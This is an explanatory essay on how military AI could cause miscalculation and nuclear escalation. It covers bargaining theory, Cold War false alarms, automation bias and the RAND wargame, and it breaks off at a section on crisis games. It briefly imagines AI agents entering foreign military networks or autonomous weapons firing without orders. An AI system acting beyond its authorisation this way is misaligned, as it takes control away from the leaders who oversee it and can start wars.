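# Artificial intelligence and miscalculation between great powers: how it could raise the risk of war and what could reduce it

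## What miscalculation means and how it can lead to war

In the study of war, miscalculation is a decision to threaten, fight or escalate based on a false belief about the other side's intentions, actions or strength, or about how it will respond. Scholars have explained many wars this way. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, lists some commonly cited cases: Germany in 1914 misjudging whether Russia and Britain would fight, North Korea misjudging whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States then misjudging whether China would defend the North.

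Armed forces are now building artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems governments use to watch their rivals, estimate their chances in a war and direct their own units. The worry is that the United States, China, Russia or another nuclear-armed state could miscalculate, as states have before, but this time because of what an AI system reported, recommended or did, and end up in a war that nobody in charge wanted. Some analysts think AI will not change that danger much, or will reduce it.

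### Deliberate war, inadvertent escalation and accident

Japan's leaders decided to attack Russia in February 1904, after their chief of staff had given them an even chance of winning. This was a deliberate war, which they chose knowing roughly what it would involve.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but the other side takes the act as more serious than intended. For example, a state might break into a rival's command network only to spy, but if the rival also sends its nuclear orders over that network, it may take the break-in for the start of an attack. Accidental escalation results from an act that the leadership did not order, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised attack. A clear example is a bomber crew hitting the wrong target.

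The RAND Corporation's 2008 study *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds depend on perception, so two governments can put them in different places without knowing it.

Miscalculation can play a part in any of these categories. Japan chose war in 1904 on a sober estimate, while Russia blundered into the same war believing that Japan would not dare to attack. An accident, too, usually leads to war only if somebody misreads it. The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. Deterrence works on an enemy who is considering deliberate escalation, but it does nothing about a crew that has strayed over a border. The remedy for that is training, discipline and clear rules of engagement. For inadvertent escalation, the RAND study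 recommends finding out the other side's thresholds and stating one's own.

A single crisis can combine all of them. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes a case in which a third party attacks a state's nuclear command system under a false flag. The victim mistakes the intrusion for the prelude to a rival's first strike and deliberately responds to an attack the rival didn't carry out.

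*Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that history offers few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a good reason to doubt that a stray drone would start a world war by itself. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss miscalculation, because leaders can authorise a war on the basis of false beliefs. In 1914, some of the leaders who authorised war were wrong about who would fight.

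Authorisation is also less orderly than it sounds. Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that even a cool-headed government makes decisions imperfectly in a crisis. The outcome can depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and how forceful one adviser is, and leaders have to act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings. Schelling thought it unreasonable to rule out, in principle, that a government could take an irrevocable step because of a false alarm.

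### Strategic stability and the fear of surprise

Such mistakes are least likely to be fatal under what nuclear strategists call strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines it as a situation in which two or more countries perceive the balance of capabilities and intentions between them as stable enough that none needs to start or escalate a war unless it deliberately chooses to. States could still go to war over core interests, but fear alone should not drive them to it.

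Stability rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country whose missile submarines would survive any attack has no need to fire on a doubtful warning, and its enemy has little to gain by firing first. Stability also depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because submarines deter an attack only if the order to fire can reach them. NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

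*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of Schelling's book, is the classic account of what can happen when stability is weak. In its example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would like to leave, and the householder would like him to. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot and will fire first in self-defence, so either may shoot to protect himself. Similarly, when surprise would give either of two countries an advantage, a small temptation to strike first seems to grow as each fears the other will act on it, until one attacks.

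Schelling asked whether this spiral survives when both sides calculate properly, and concluded that it mostly does not. In his example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous exchange at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. Neither side wants a war, since even a successful surprise attack is worth only half as much as peace. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking even though it had chosen not to, which could represent irrationality or someone launching the attack by mistake.

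With a chance of 20 per cent on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both hold back. At 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. The better choice changes at 50 per cent. Below that level, fear of the other side's fear adds no further risk, because each side can see that the other has no sufficient reason to attack. Above it, war is certain, even if only one side's chance is that high, because its rival attacks to forestall it and it attacks because it knows the rival will.

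The popularly imagined spiral of fear does occur if people respond with nervousness rather than calculation. One person's fear makes him more likely to fire, the other sees this and becomes more afraid, and each continues to increase the other's fear.

In Schelling's model, whether a state should strike first depends on the chance that its rival will attack by mistake and on the gain from surprise. If *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack on a scale where peace is worth 1, striking first becomes the better choice once the chance of a mistaken attack exceeds 1 − *h*. That threshold is 50 per cent when *h* is 0.5, but only 10 per cent when *h* is 0.9. Strategists value second-strike capability because it keeps *h* low. Schelling drew the odd but correct corollary that a state may benefit from reducing its own capacity for surprise, or even from paying to improve its enemy's alert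 system.

But his reassuring result assumes that both sides can see both chances clearly. That assumption was optimistic in 1958, and it is more so for forces that run on software because, as Horowitz notes, outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is.

### Why states fight when a deal would suit them both

Unlike the two gunmen in Schelling's example, countries usually have something to quarrel about, and Fearon asks why they do not settle. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war produces. A rational account of war must therefore explain what stops them from reaching that agreement.

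Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, war would cost each side 10, and the true odds of winning are even. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to country A, which should accept any settlement that gives it more. The same is true of country B, so B should accept any settlement that gives A less than 60. Both sides therefore do better than war if A gets between 40 and 60, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize's value, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. This range exists because war is costly, provided neither government likes gambling for its own sake and the prize can be divided.

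Now suppose A wrongly believes it will win 75 per cent of the time. It values war at 75 − 10 = 65, so it demands at least that much. B, which has the odds right, offers at most 60. No deal is acceptable to both, and they fight because A has misjudged its chances.

A's overestimate rules out a deal only if it exceeds the two sides' combined costs, here 20 points. Had A put its chances at 65 per cent, it would have settled for 55, and a deal would still have been possible. A nuclear war might cost each side 60 points or more, and then even an A that was certain of victory would have reason to settle. Overconfidence about the odds is thus most dangerous where leaders expect a war to be short, conventional and low in cost.

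War can also start when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose both know the odds are even, but A overestimates B's reluctance to fight. A demands 60, thinking that is the most B will accept. But B's cost of war is only 2, so it would concede at most 52, and it goes to war.

In either case, Fearon argues, A cannot find out simply by asking its rival, because states hold private information about their strength and resolve and have incentives to misrepresent it. A government that says "we will fight for this" gets a better deal if its rival believes it. Every government therefore has reason to say so, whether or not it would fight, and the rival learns nothing from the statement.

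On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant the warning, but Berlin discounted it. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because the question would have shown how far Germany stood behind Austria.

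A state can make a threat believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, because a state that was bluffing would be reluctant to do it. But such signals are very often convincing because they create a real risk of war.

The Russo-Japanese war shows the same problem with relative strength. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win and the Japanese thought their chances were about even, so the two sides' estimated probabilities of victory added up to far more than one. Japan had the better intelligence service and the more accurate picture, but it could not share what it knew. The Russians would have had no reason to believe claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. Better information on one side did not prevent that war, so AI that improves intelligence would not necessarily make wars rarer.

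Fearon's framework also takes in the fear of surprise. Return to the even match and suppose that whoever attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time. A now needs at least 60 − 10 = 50 to keep it from attacking. B, which would likewise win 60 per cent by going first, also needs 50. The range from 40 to 60 has shrunk to a single point, and any further advantage to the attacker removes it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars unaided. He thinks they leave less room for every other kind of error. (He has a separate account of wars that start because power is shifting and the rising side cannot bind itself to restraint.)

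Gartzke's 1999 reply, *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. Many disputes involve hidden information and incentives to bluff, but few end in fighting. On this view, explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Forecasts about AI are limited in the same way, and can at most show that a technology changes the odds of war.

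### Where AI enters

Estimated world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's report (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). Most of what this money buys is software that finds patterns in data, whereas older military software follows rules that a programmer wrote.

- Sensor classifiers label what a camera, radar or satellite picks up. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which dates from 2017, used neural networks to recognise and sort targets in surveillance data.
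- Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions to a commander who formally decides. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process intelligence for targeting, belong here.
- Language models train on large amounts of text, produce text, and can reason, advise and operate software. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used one from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.
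- Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human order.
- Software agents are language models with a goal and a set of tools. They carry out long strings of actions on computer networks with little supervision.

Errors can arise at three points. The first is when a state interprets its rival's actions and statements. A classifier may report a missile launch that did not happen, or a language model may summarise a rival's ambiguous statement as a threat. Horowitz notes that designers of a warning algorithm would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

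AI could also lead states to misjudge their relative strength. If a planning tool puts the chance of victory at 75 per cent when it is 50, the state using it is in the same position as A in Fearon's example. Officers may pass the number upwards unchallenged because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A state also knows better than its rival how well its new system would work in battle, and has reason to hide or exaggerate this.

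Miscalculation can also involve a state's control of its own forces. An autonomous vessel could fire on a patrol boat, or an AI agent could enter a foreign military network, without orders from the leadership. This is the chance of a mistaken attack that Schelling described, and the other side's estimate of that chance matters as much as the actual chance.

AI can also have the opposite effect in all three cases. A classifier that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to check a warning before they respond. Software might also make fewer mistakes than tired, angry or undertrained people. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, adds that armed forces want their weapons to work and their leaders want to keep control of nuclear use, so the more alarming scenarios require states to act against strong habits.

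He does not think anyone can yet say which tendency will be stronger. The integration of AI into nuclear systems is at too early a stage to assess empirically, and he doubts that the evidence supports even a weak claim about its effect on stability. The best-known machine error in the nuclear record, the Soviet false alarm of 1983, did not involve machine learning. He predicts from theory that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways.

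## False warnings and misplaced trust in machines

Warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and each time the people on duty found the mistake. AI might make such mistakes rarer or harder to find, depending a good deal on where in the system it is used.

### How missile warning works

American missile warning begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket's engines. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has risen above their horizon. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the oldest of these radar sites, which the United States built in Alaska, Greenland and Britain between 1957 and 1967 to watch the shortest routes over the Arctic. The United States later added radars facing the oceans to look for missiles fired from submarines. Command centres collect the data, and their software works out where and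 when each missile will land.

The main safeguard against false warnings is that sensors have to agree. In the American system, at least two different and independent sensor systems must detect a threat before there is an alert (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). If a satellite reports a launch, a radar or an airborne sensor must confirm it. Officers then review the data before anything reaches the president.

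This safeguard works only where different sensors cover the same area. Hays notes that the United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that could approach from the south. If a satellite reported such an attack, fewer radars could confirm or refute it.

Machine learning could help at most of these stages. A classifier could judge whether a flash of heat is a missile, a space launch or a fire. Other software could combine satellite and radar data (sensor fusion) to tell warheads from decoys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Hays thinks that AI further in the future would reduce false alarms by dividing tracking duties among American and allied radars.

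### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and at other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. The screens at the different command posts matched only because they all received their data from the same source.

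On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing without any pattern and different command posts saw different things. The warning stations had detected no missiles. The fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero, and the chip had been turning some of the zeros into twos.

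On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He doubted the warning because the system was new, ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellite misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

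Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to establish, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. But Petrov's report did keep them from believing a false warning at a tense time.

None of the three alarms involved machine learning. The first came from misplaced data and the second from broken hardware. The 1983 alarm most resembles an error a classifier might make, since Oko mistook one pattern of light for another. In all three cases, officers found the mistake using information that had not passed through the faulty part of the system.

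### What a second sensor is worth

Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good sensor will be false. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an attack is under way each time a sensor checks the sky, and that the sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. About 99 of every 100 alarms would then be false.

In 100 million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

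A second sensor of the same quality that makes its mistakes independently would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only one of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors reported an attack, they would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

If the second sensor instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 of them pass the check. An alarm from both sensors is then real only about 2 per cent of the time, hardly more often than an alarm from one.

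| Arrangement | Attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, the second repeating one in 100 of the first's false alarms | 98 | about 100 | 49% |
| Two sensors, the second repeating half of them | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

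The fourth row is the most worrying for designers because it shows that if two sensors share just one in a hundred of their false alarms, an alarm from both is no more likely to be real than false. The second row shows that cutting a single sensor's false alarm rate to a tenth helps much less than adding an independent sensor.

Machine learning creates new ways for satellites and radars to make the same mistake. Their classifiers might be trained on the same simulated attacks, or built on the same underlying model, and so fail on the same unfamiliar event. Software that combines their data could also use a satellite's report to decide where a radar looks and how weak a signal it accepts, so the radar's detection would no longer be independent confirmation. An officer would still see two sensors in agreement, and might believe that the rule requiring two independent sensors had been met.

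Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries that such errors could spread through linked systems. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, adds that many of the relevant systems lie outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Intelligence and surveillance software can shape what leaders believe about a rival without their knowing that AI was involved.

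That also affects the calculation, because the one-in-a-million figure is only an estimate. In a crisis, officers might put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand. On that estimate, a single alarm from the same sensor would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. If they chose that figure because a language model had wrongly assessed the rival's intentions, the model's error could lead them to trust a false alarm.

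In 1979, officers could still contact individual stations to find out what they had detected. A state that adds sensor fusion software can keep that option as long as it also keeps the raw data and the people who know how to read it.

### Automation bias

The officers who check a warning are in effect a second sensor. If they approve half of the machine's false alarms, their approval adds as little evidence as the second sensor does in the last row of the table. Automation bias therefore matters a great deal in warning. Psychologists divide it into errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which a person does what the machine recommends despite good evidence that it is wrong.

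In a 1999 experiment that Horowitz cites, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse than those who had no aid. They missed events the aid had failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

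*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to study who is most prone to this bias. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, some saw a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their minds. The experimenters also varied how well tested the source was said to be.

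People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to taking its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew a lot. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and no lives depended on whether they identified an aircraft correctly. Trained officers might well behave differently. Still, an armed force that introduces an AI system with a short course could leave its crews with the same amount of knowledge that did the most harm in the experiment.

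Soldiers made comparable errors in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American battery of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the unit's system reported a ballistic missile.

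Horowitz attributes these deaths to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe, but that is probably only part of the explanation. British investigators thought the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had not been working, and the Patriot crew had very little time to decide.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, giving the batteries millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate was likely to cause a death. Iraqi missiles were rare by comparison, so a crew that treated every report of one as probably true was making the same mistake as in the sensor example.

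### How trust changes over time

Horowitz argues that trust in a new technology tends to go through three stages. At first, people think it works better than it does. Then accidents and disappointments make them distrust it, even after it has improved. With experience, their expectations eventually match what it can do.

The first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability, because armed forces may give warning tasks to software that is not ready. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy an algorithm but researchers have not yet solved its reliability problems. Researchers might fix these problems sooner if progress were fast, and armed forces would not put such systems into service if it were slow.

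The second stage, distrust, can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to repeating rifles that already worked, which probably made their army less effective. In missile warning, officers who distrusted a good algorithm might ignore it when it correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz concedes that slightly too much distrust could be useful here, because it would help guard against automation bias.

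He predicts that states confident in their second strike will be more careful with AI because they would gain little from a faster but less reliable system. A government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike has more reason to accept less reliability in exchange for speed. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to do so, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear delivery systems is consistent with this reasoning.

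The type of government may matter too. An autocrat who worries that officers would disobey a launch order could see automation as a way to remove them. Such a ruler might prefer to do without officers like Petrov, who reported a malfunction when his equipment showed an attack.

All this assumes that governments understand their own position. A state that underestimates how secure its forces are could take unnecessary risks with AI.

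### Better sensors and wary officers

There is a good case that AI will make false warnings less dangerous. Besides the extra time that faster detection would give leaders, Horowitz points to the strict tests armed forces run on their systems and their strong reasons to train operators against automation bias. Some Chinese scholars also see benefits. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

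The sensor example supports part of this. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would remove 90 per cent of the occasions on which somebody might make a terrible mistake. That is a large gain, even though 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would still be false.

But the officers would have less practice at dealing with false alarms. If they saw one every ten years instead of every year, they might not learn to doubt the machine. Petrov was suspicious partly because Oko was new. If Oko had then worked almost faultlessly for a decade, his successor might have found it harder to report a malfunction.

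It is also unclear how warning crews would reach Horowitz's third stage. A doctor who uses an algorithm to read scans eventually finds out which patients were ill. Missile warning officers have seen false alarms but never a real nuclear attack, so they cannot learn from experience how well a classifier would recognise one. They can practise on simulations, but those may resemble the ones used to train the classifier.

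Officers correctly judged warnings to be false in 1979, 1980 and 1983. That is encouraging, but these cases are too few to tell us how often human judgement would fail. Horowitz connects this to an old argument about nuclear accidents. Some scholars think the world was lucky to get through the Cold War, drawing on Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. On that view, any added complexity is dangerous. Others give more credit to planning and training, and can be less worried about AI.

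AI would be most likely to help as an additional check. Software could look for innocent explanations of an alarm, such as sunlight on clouds or a test message, using data that the original sensor did not supply. If it could only cast doubt on a warning, not raise one, it would add no false alarms. It could still wrongly dismiss a real attack, though a state with a secure second strike could survive that error better than a state without one. The case for AI is much weaker where a state uses it to replace one of its two sensors or some of its officers on watch.

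### AI in American, Chinese and Russian nuclear command

Much of the American nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) is already automated, but the software mostly follows fixed rules. Saltini and colleagues list programs that assess threats, track the readiness of nuclear forces, and compose launch messages once a person has decided to launch.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while people would keep authority over the use of nuclear weapons. He also spoke of opportunities to move towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of the work had yet to be done.

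Six months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes. He may have meant only warning, authorising and launching, since he thought AI was almost certain to be used in neighbouring systems.

Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that AI integration has begun, but their evidence is indirect. For example, they infer that a naval data link will probably use AI, although its manufacturer does not mention it. They also cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear laboratories. That work shows that the laboratories are testing language models, but it provides little evidence about warning systems.

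The most recent assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026), is more cautious. It reports that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon was also bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Saalman's survey likewise finds signs of AI in the maintenance, testing and planning of American nuclear forces. None of this shows that a machine-learning system now decides whether the United States is under attack.

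Less is known about China. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control mentions strategic early warning and rapid response, and analysts believe China is building new radars and warning satellites. Saalman, relying largely on technical, media and industry reports, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems thought to use AI. Saltini and colleagues note that China could adopt new technology faster than the United States or Russia because it has less old equipment to work around.

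Yuan (2026) writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that public information about AI in China's nuclear forces is hard to find. He reports that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI for NC3 and want people to remain central. They worry about errors nobody can explain, too little time to decide, and enemies corrupting training data so that a system misidentifies what it detects. What the armed forces are doing may differ from these analysts' views.

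Horowitz's evidence on Russia concerns delivery systems more than warning systems. He discusses Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Vladimir Putin described in 2018, and notes that outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. He also describes Perimeter, a Soviet system sometimes called the Dead Hand, which is the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear launch.

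By most accounts, Perimeter was designed to detect a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Experts still argue about how much of this was automatic and whether the Soviet Union ever deployed all of it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty.

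Perimeter did not depend on machine learning, but it shows that automation can reduce the pressure to act on a doubtful warning as well as add to the danger. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said that it was partly intended to restrain leaders who might otherwise launch too soon. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait to find out whether a warning was real. The danger was that the system might itself mistake something else for a nuclear attack when nobody was able to answer it.

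## Speed and automatic responses

In 1979 and 1980, American officers needed only a few minutes to contact the warning stations and learn that no missiles were coming. Many analysts fear that AI will speed up war so much that people will not have those minutes. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI shortens the time between detecting a target and attacking it.
2. Rivals must match the pace or lose, so they hand more decisions to machines.
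3. Officers and leaders lose the time they would have used to question a report, consult one another or signal restraint.
4. A small clash can therefore grow into a large one before anyone in charge understands it.

Some writers call the result a "flash war". Garcia adds in *AI in military decision-making* (2026) that leaders may feel compelled to pre-approve responses before they fully understand the situation.

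### Where machines are faster

AI probably speeds up targeting. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports that the United States has used it to pass dozens of potential Russian targets a day to Ukrainian forces. AI shortens the time people spend searching through data and choosing what to hit, but that may be a small part of an operation that depends on moving a fleet, since AI does not make ships sail faster.

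In missile defence, the time a person needs to approve a shot can be nearly all the time available. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile skimming the sea 25 kilometres away. The missile arrives in less than a minute and a half if it flies at just under the speed of sound, and in less than 30 seconds at almost three times the speed of sound. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses Phalanx, a last-ditch gun on US Navy ships, to show how a person who has to approve each shot can become a liability.

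Navies have used Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships, for decades without starting a flash war. One reason is that it shoots at things about to hit the ship. The attacker loses a missile it has already fired, so it has little new reason to retaliate. The argument that fast automatic responses could escalate a conflict depends on machines that strike back at the launcher or at something else the enemy values.

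Rivals are less certain to automate those attacks. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, believes competition may eventually force them to. But in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he said that people still controlled most drones remotely and that it would take decades for the pace of war to exceed human thought. Horowitz argues that armed forces also dislike giving up control. A navy might well automate its defences but not its attacks.

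### When a clash grows and when it dies out

Speed alone does not make a clash grow. That depends on how strongly each side answers the other.

If each side replies with 1.2 times the force it has just received, the increases compound, and the tenth reply is about six times as large as the first act. If each side replies with 0.8 times the force instead, the tenth reply is about a tenth as large.

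The faster each side replies, the more replies take place before anyone can stop them. The results below assume that leaders need half an hour to learn of a clash and order a halt.

| Time between replies | Replies in half an hour | Size of the last reply at 1.2 | Size of the last reply at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 minutes | 10 | 6.2 | 0.11 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 237 | 0.001 |

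(The first act counts as 1.) A real force would run out of missiles before it reached 237. Still, the table shows that faster machines make a growing clash much worse and end a shrinking one sooner.

The multiplier can exceed 1 even if neither side wants escalation. If both intend to reply in kind but each overestimates the blow it received by 20 per cent, the effect is the same as a deliberate policy of hitting back harder.

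One side can also stop the escalation on its own. If one side replies with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 0.9, and the fighting slowly dies out. The more restrained side takes more damage than it inflicts, and it may not know that its restraint is working, because it cannot inspect the rules in its rival's software.

### The flash crash

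The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and regained most of the loss in less than an hour.

American regulators traced the crash partly to a program selling about $4 billion of stock-index futures for an investment fund. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began passing them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Economists still argue about how much this program mattered, but the regulators' account describes feedback among systems that were all following their instructions.

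An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

An exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, but states have no equivalent body above them, and the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Johnson points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* that no authority in international relations can enforce fail-safes based on shared rules. Each state could still build automatic halts into its own systems.

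War differs from the stock market in other ways, some of which make it look safer. Most military responses take far longer than a trade because aircraft have to fly and crews have to reload, though software that answers cyberattacks could react almost as fast as a trading program. Investors can make money by buying when prices have fallen too far, which helps to end a crash. War has no equivalent, but fear of nuclear retaliation gives leaders a powerful reason to stop if they learn of the escalation in time.

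### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that RAND used to explore these dangers. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The Japanese Sasakawa Peace Foundation later published an account of the main moves.

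The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. American and Japanese warships then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully autonomous settings, while China only watched.

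China's AI next ordered a blockade of Japan with one destroyer outside one port. The American players could not see the point of it, and it failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

The two allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. These were the first deaths, and "it was a different game after that", the study's lead author, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China fired missiles at the allied fleets. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

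RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But the moves in the Sasakawa account are better evidence that the Americans did not understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions, and that China may have thought destroying machines carried little risk because nobody died. The decision to sink the submarine changed the conflict most, and it was made by people who had run out of patience.

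Players also used their autonomy settings to signal resolve. Horowitz discussed a similar idea in a 2019 paper that Keating describes, using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a hypothetical example. If President Kennedy had used ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the American blockade line, and Soviet leaders had believed this, the threat might have deterred them more than one he could withdraw. But he would have been unable to change his mind about an ambiguous case.

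In RAND's analysis of the game, the allies' arrangement was safer than China's because people made most of the allies' decisions and machines faced most of the danger. On China's side, machines made most of the decisions and people faced most of the danger. But the allies' caution let China decide when to escalate, so a government that studied the game might conclude that it should automate more.

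This was one game with one group of players, and RAND called the work exploratory. Another group might have ignored the lone destroyer or spared the submarine. Players in a tabletop game also have to imagine how the machines would behave, so we cannot learn from the game how real machines would behave.

### Schneider's crisis games

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has worked on crisis games that many teams play separately, which allows researchers to compare their choices. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, report the results of one with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. (Schneider is one of the co-authors.)

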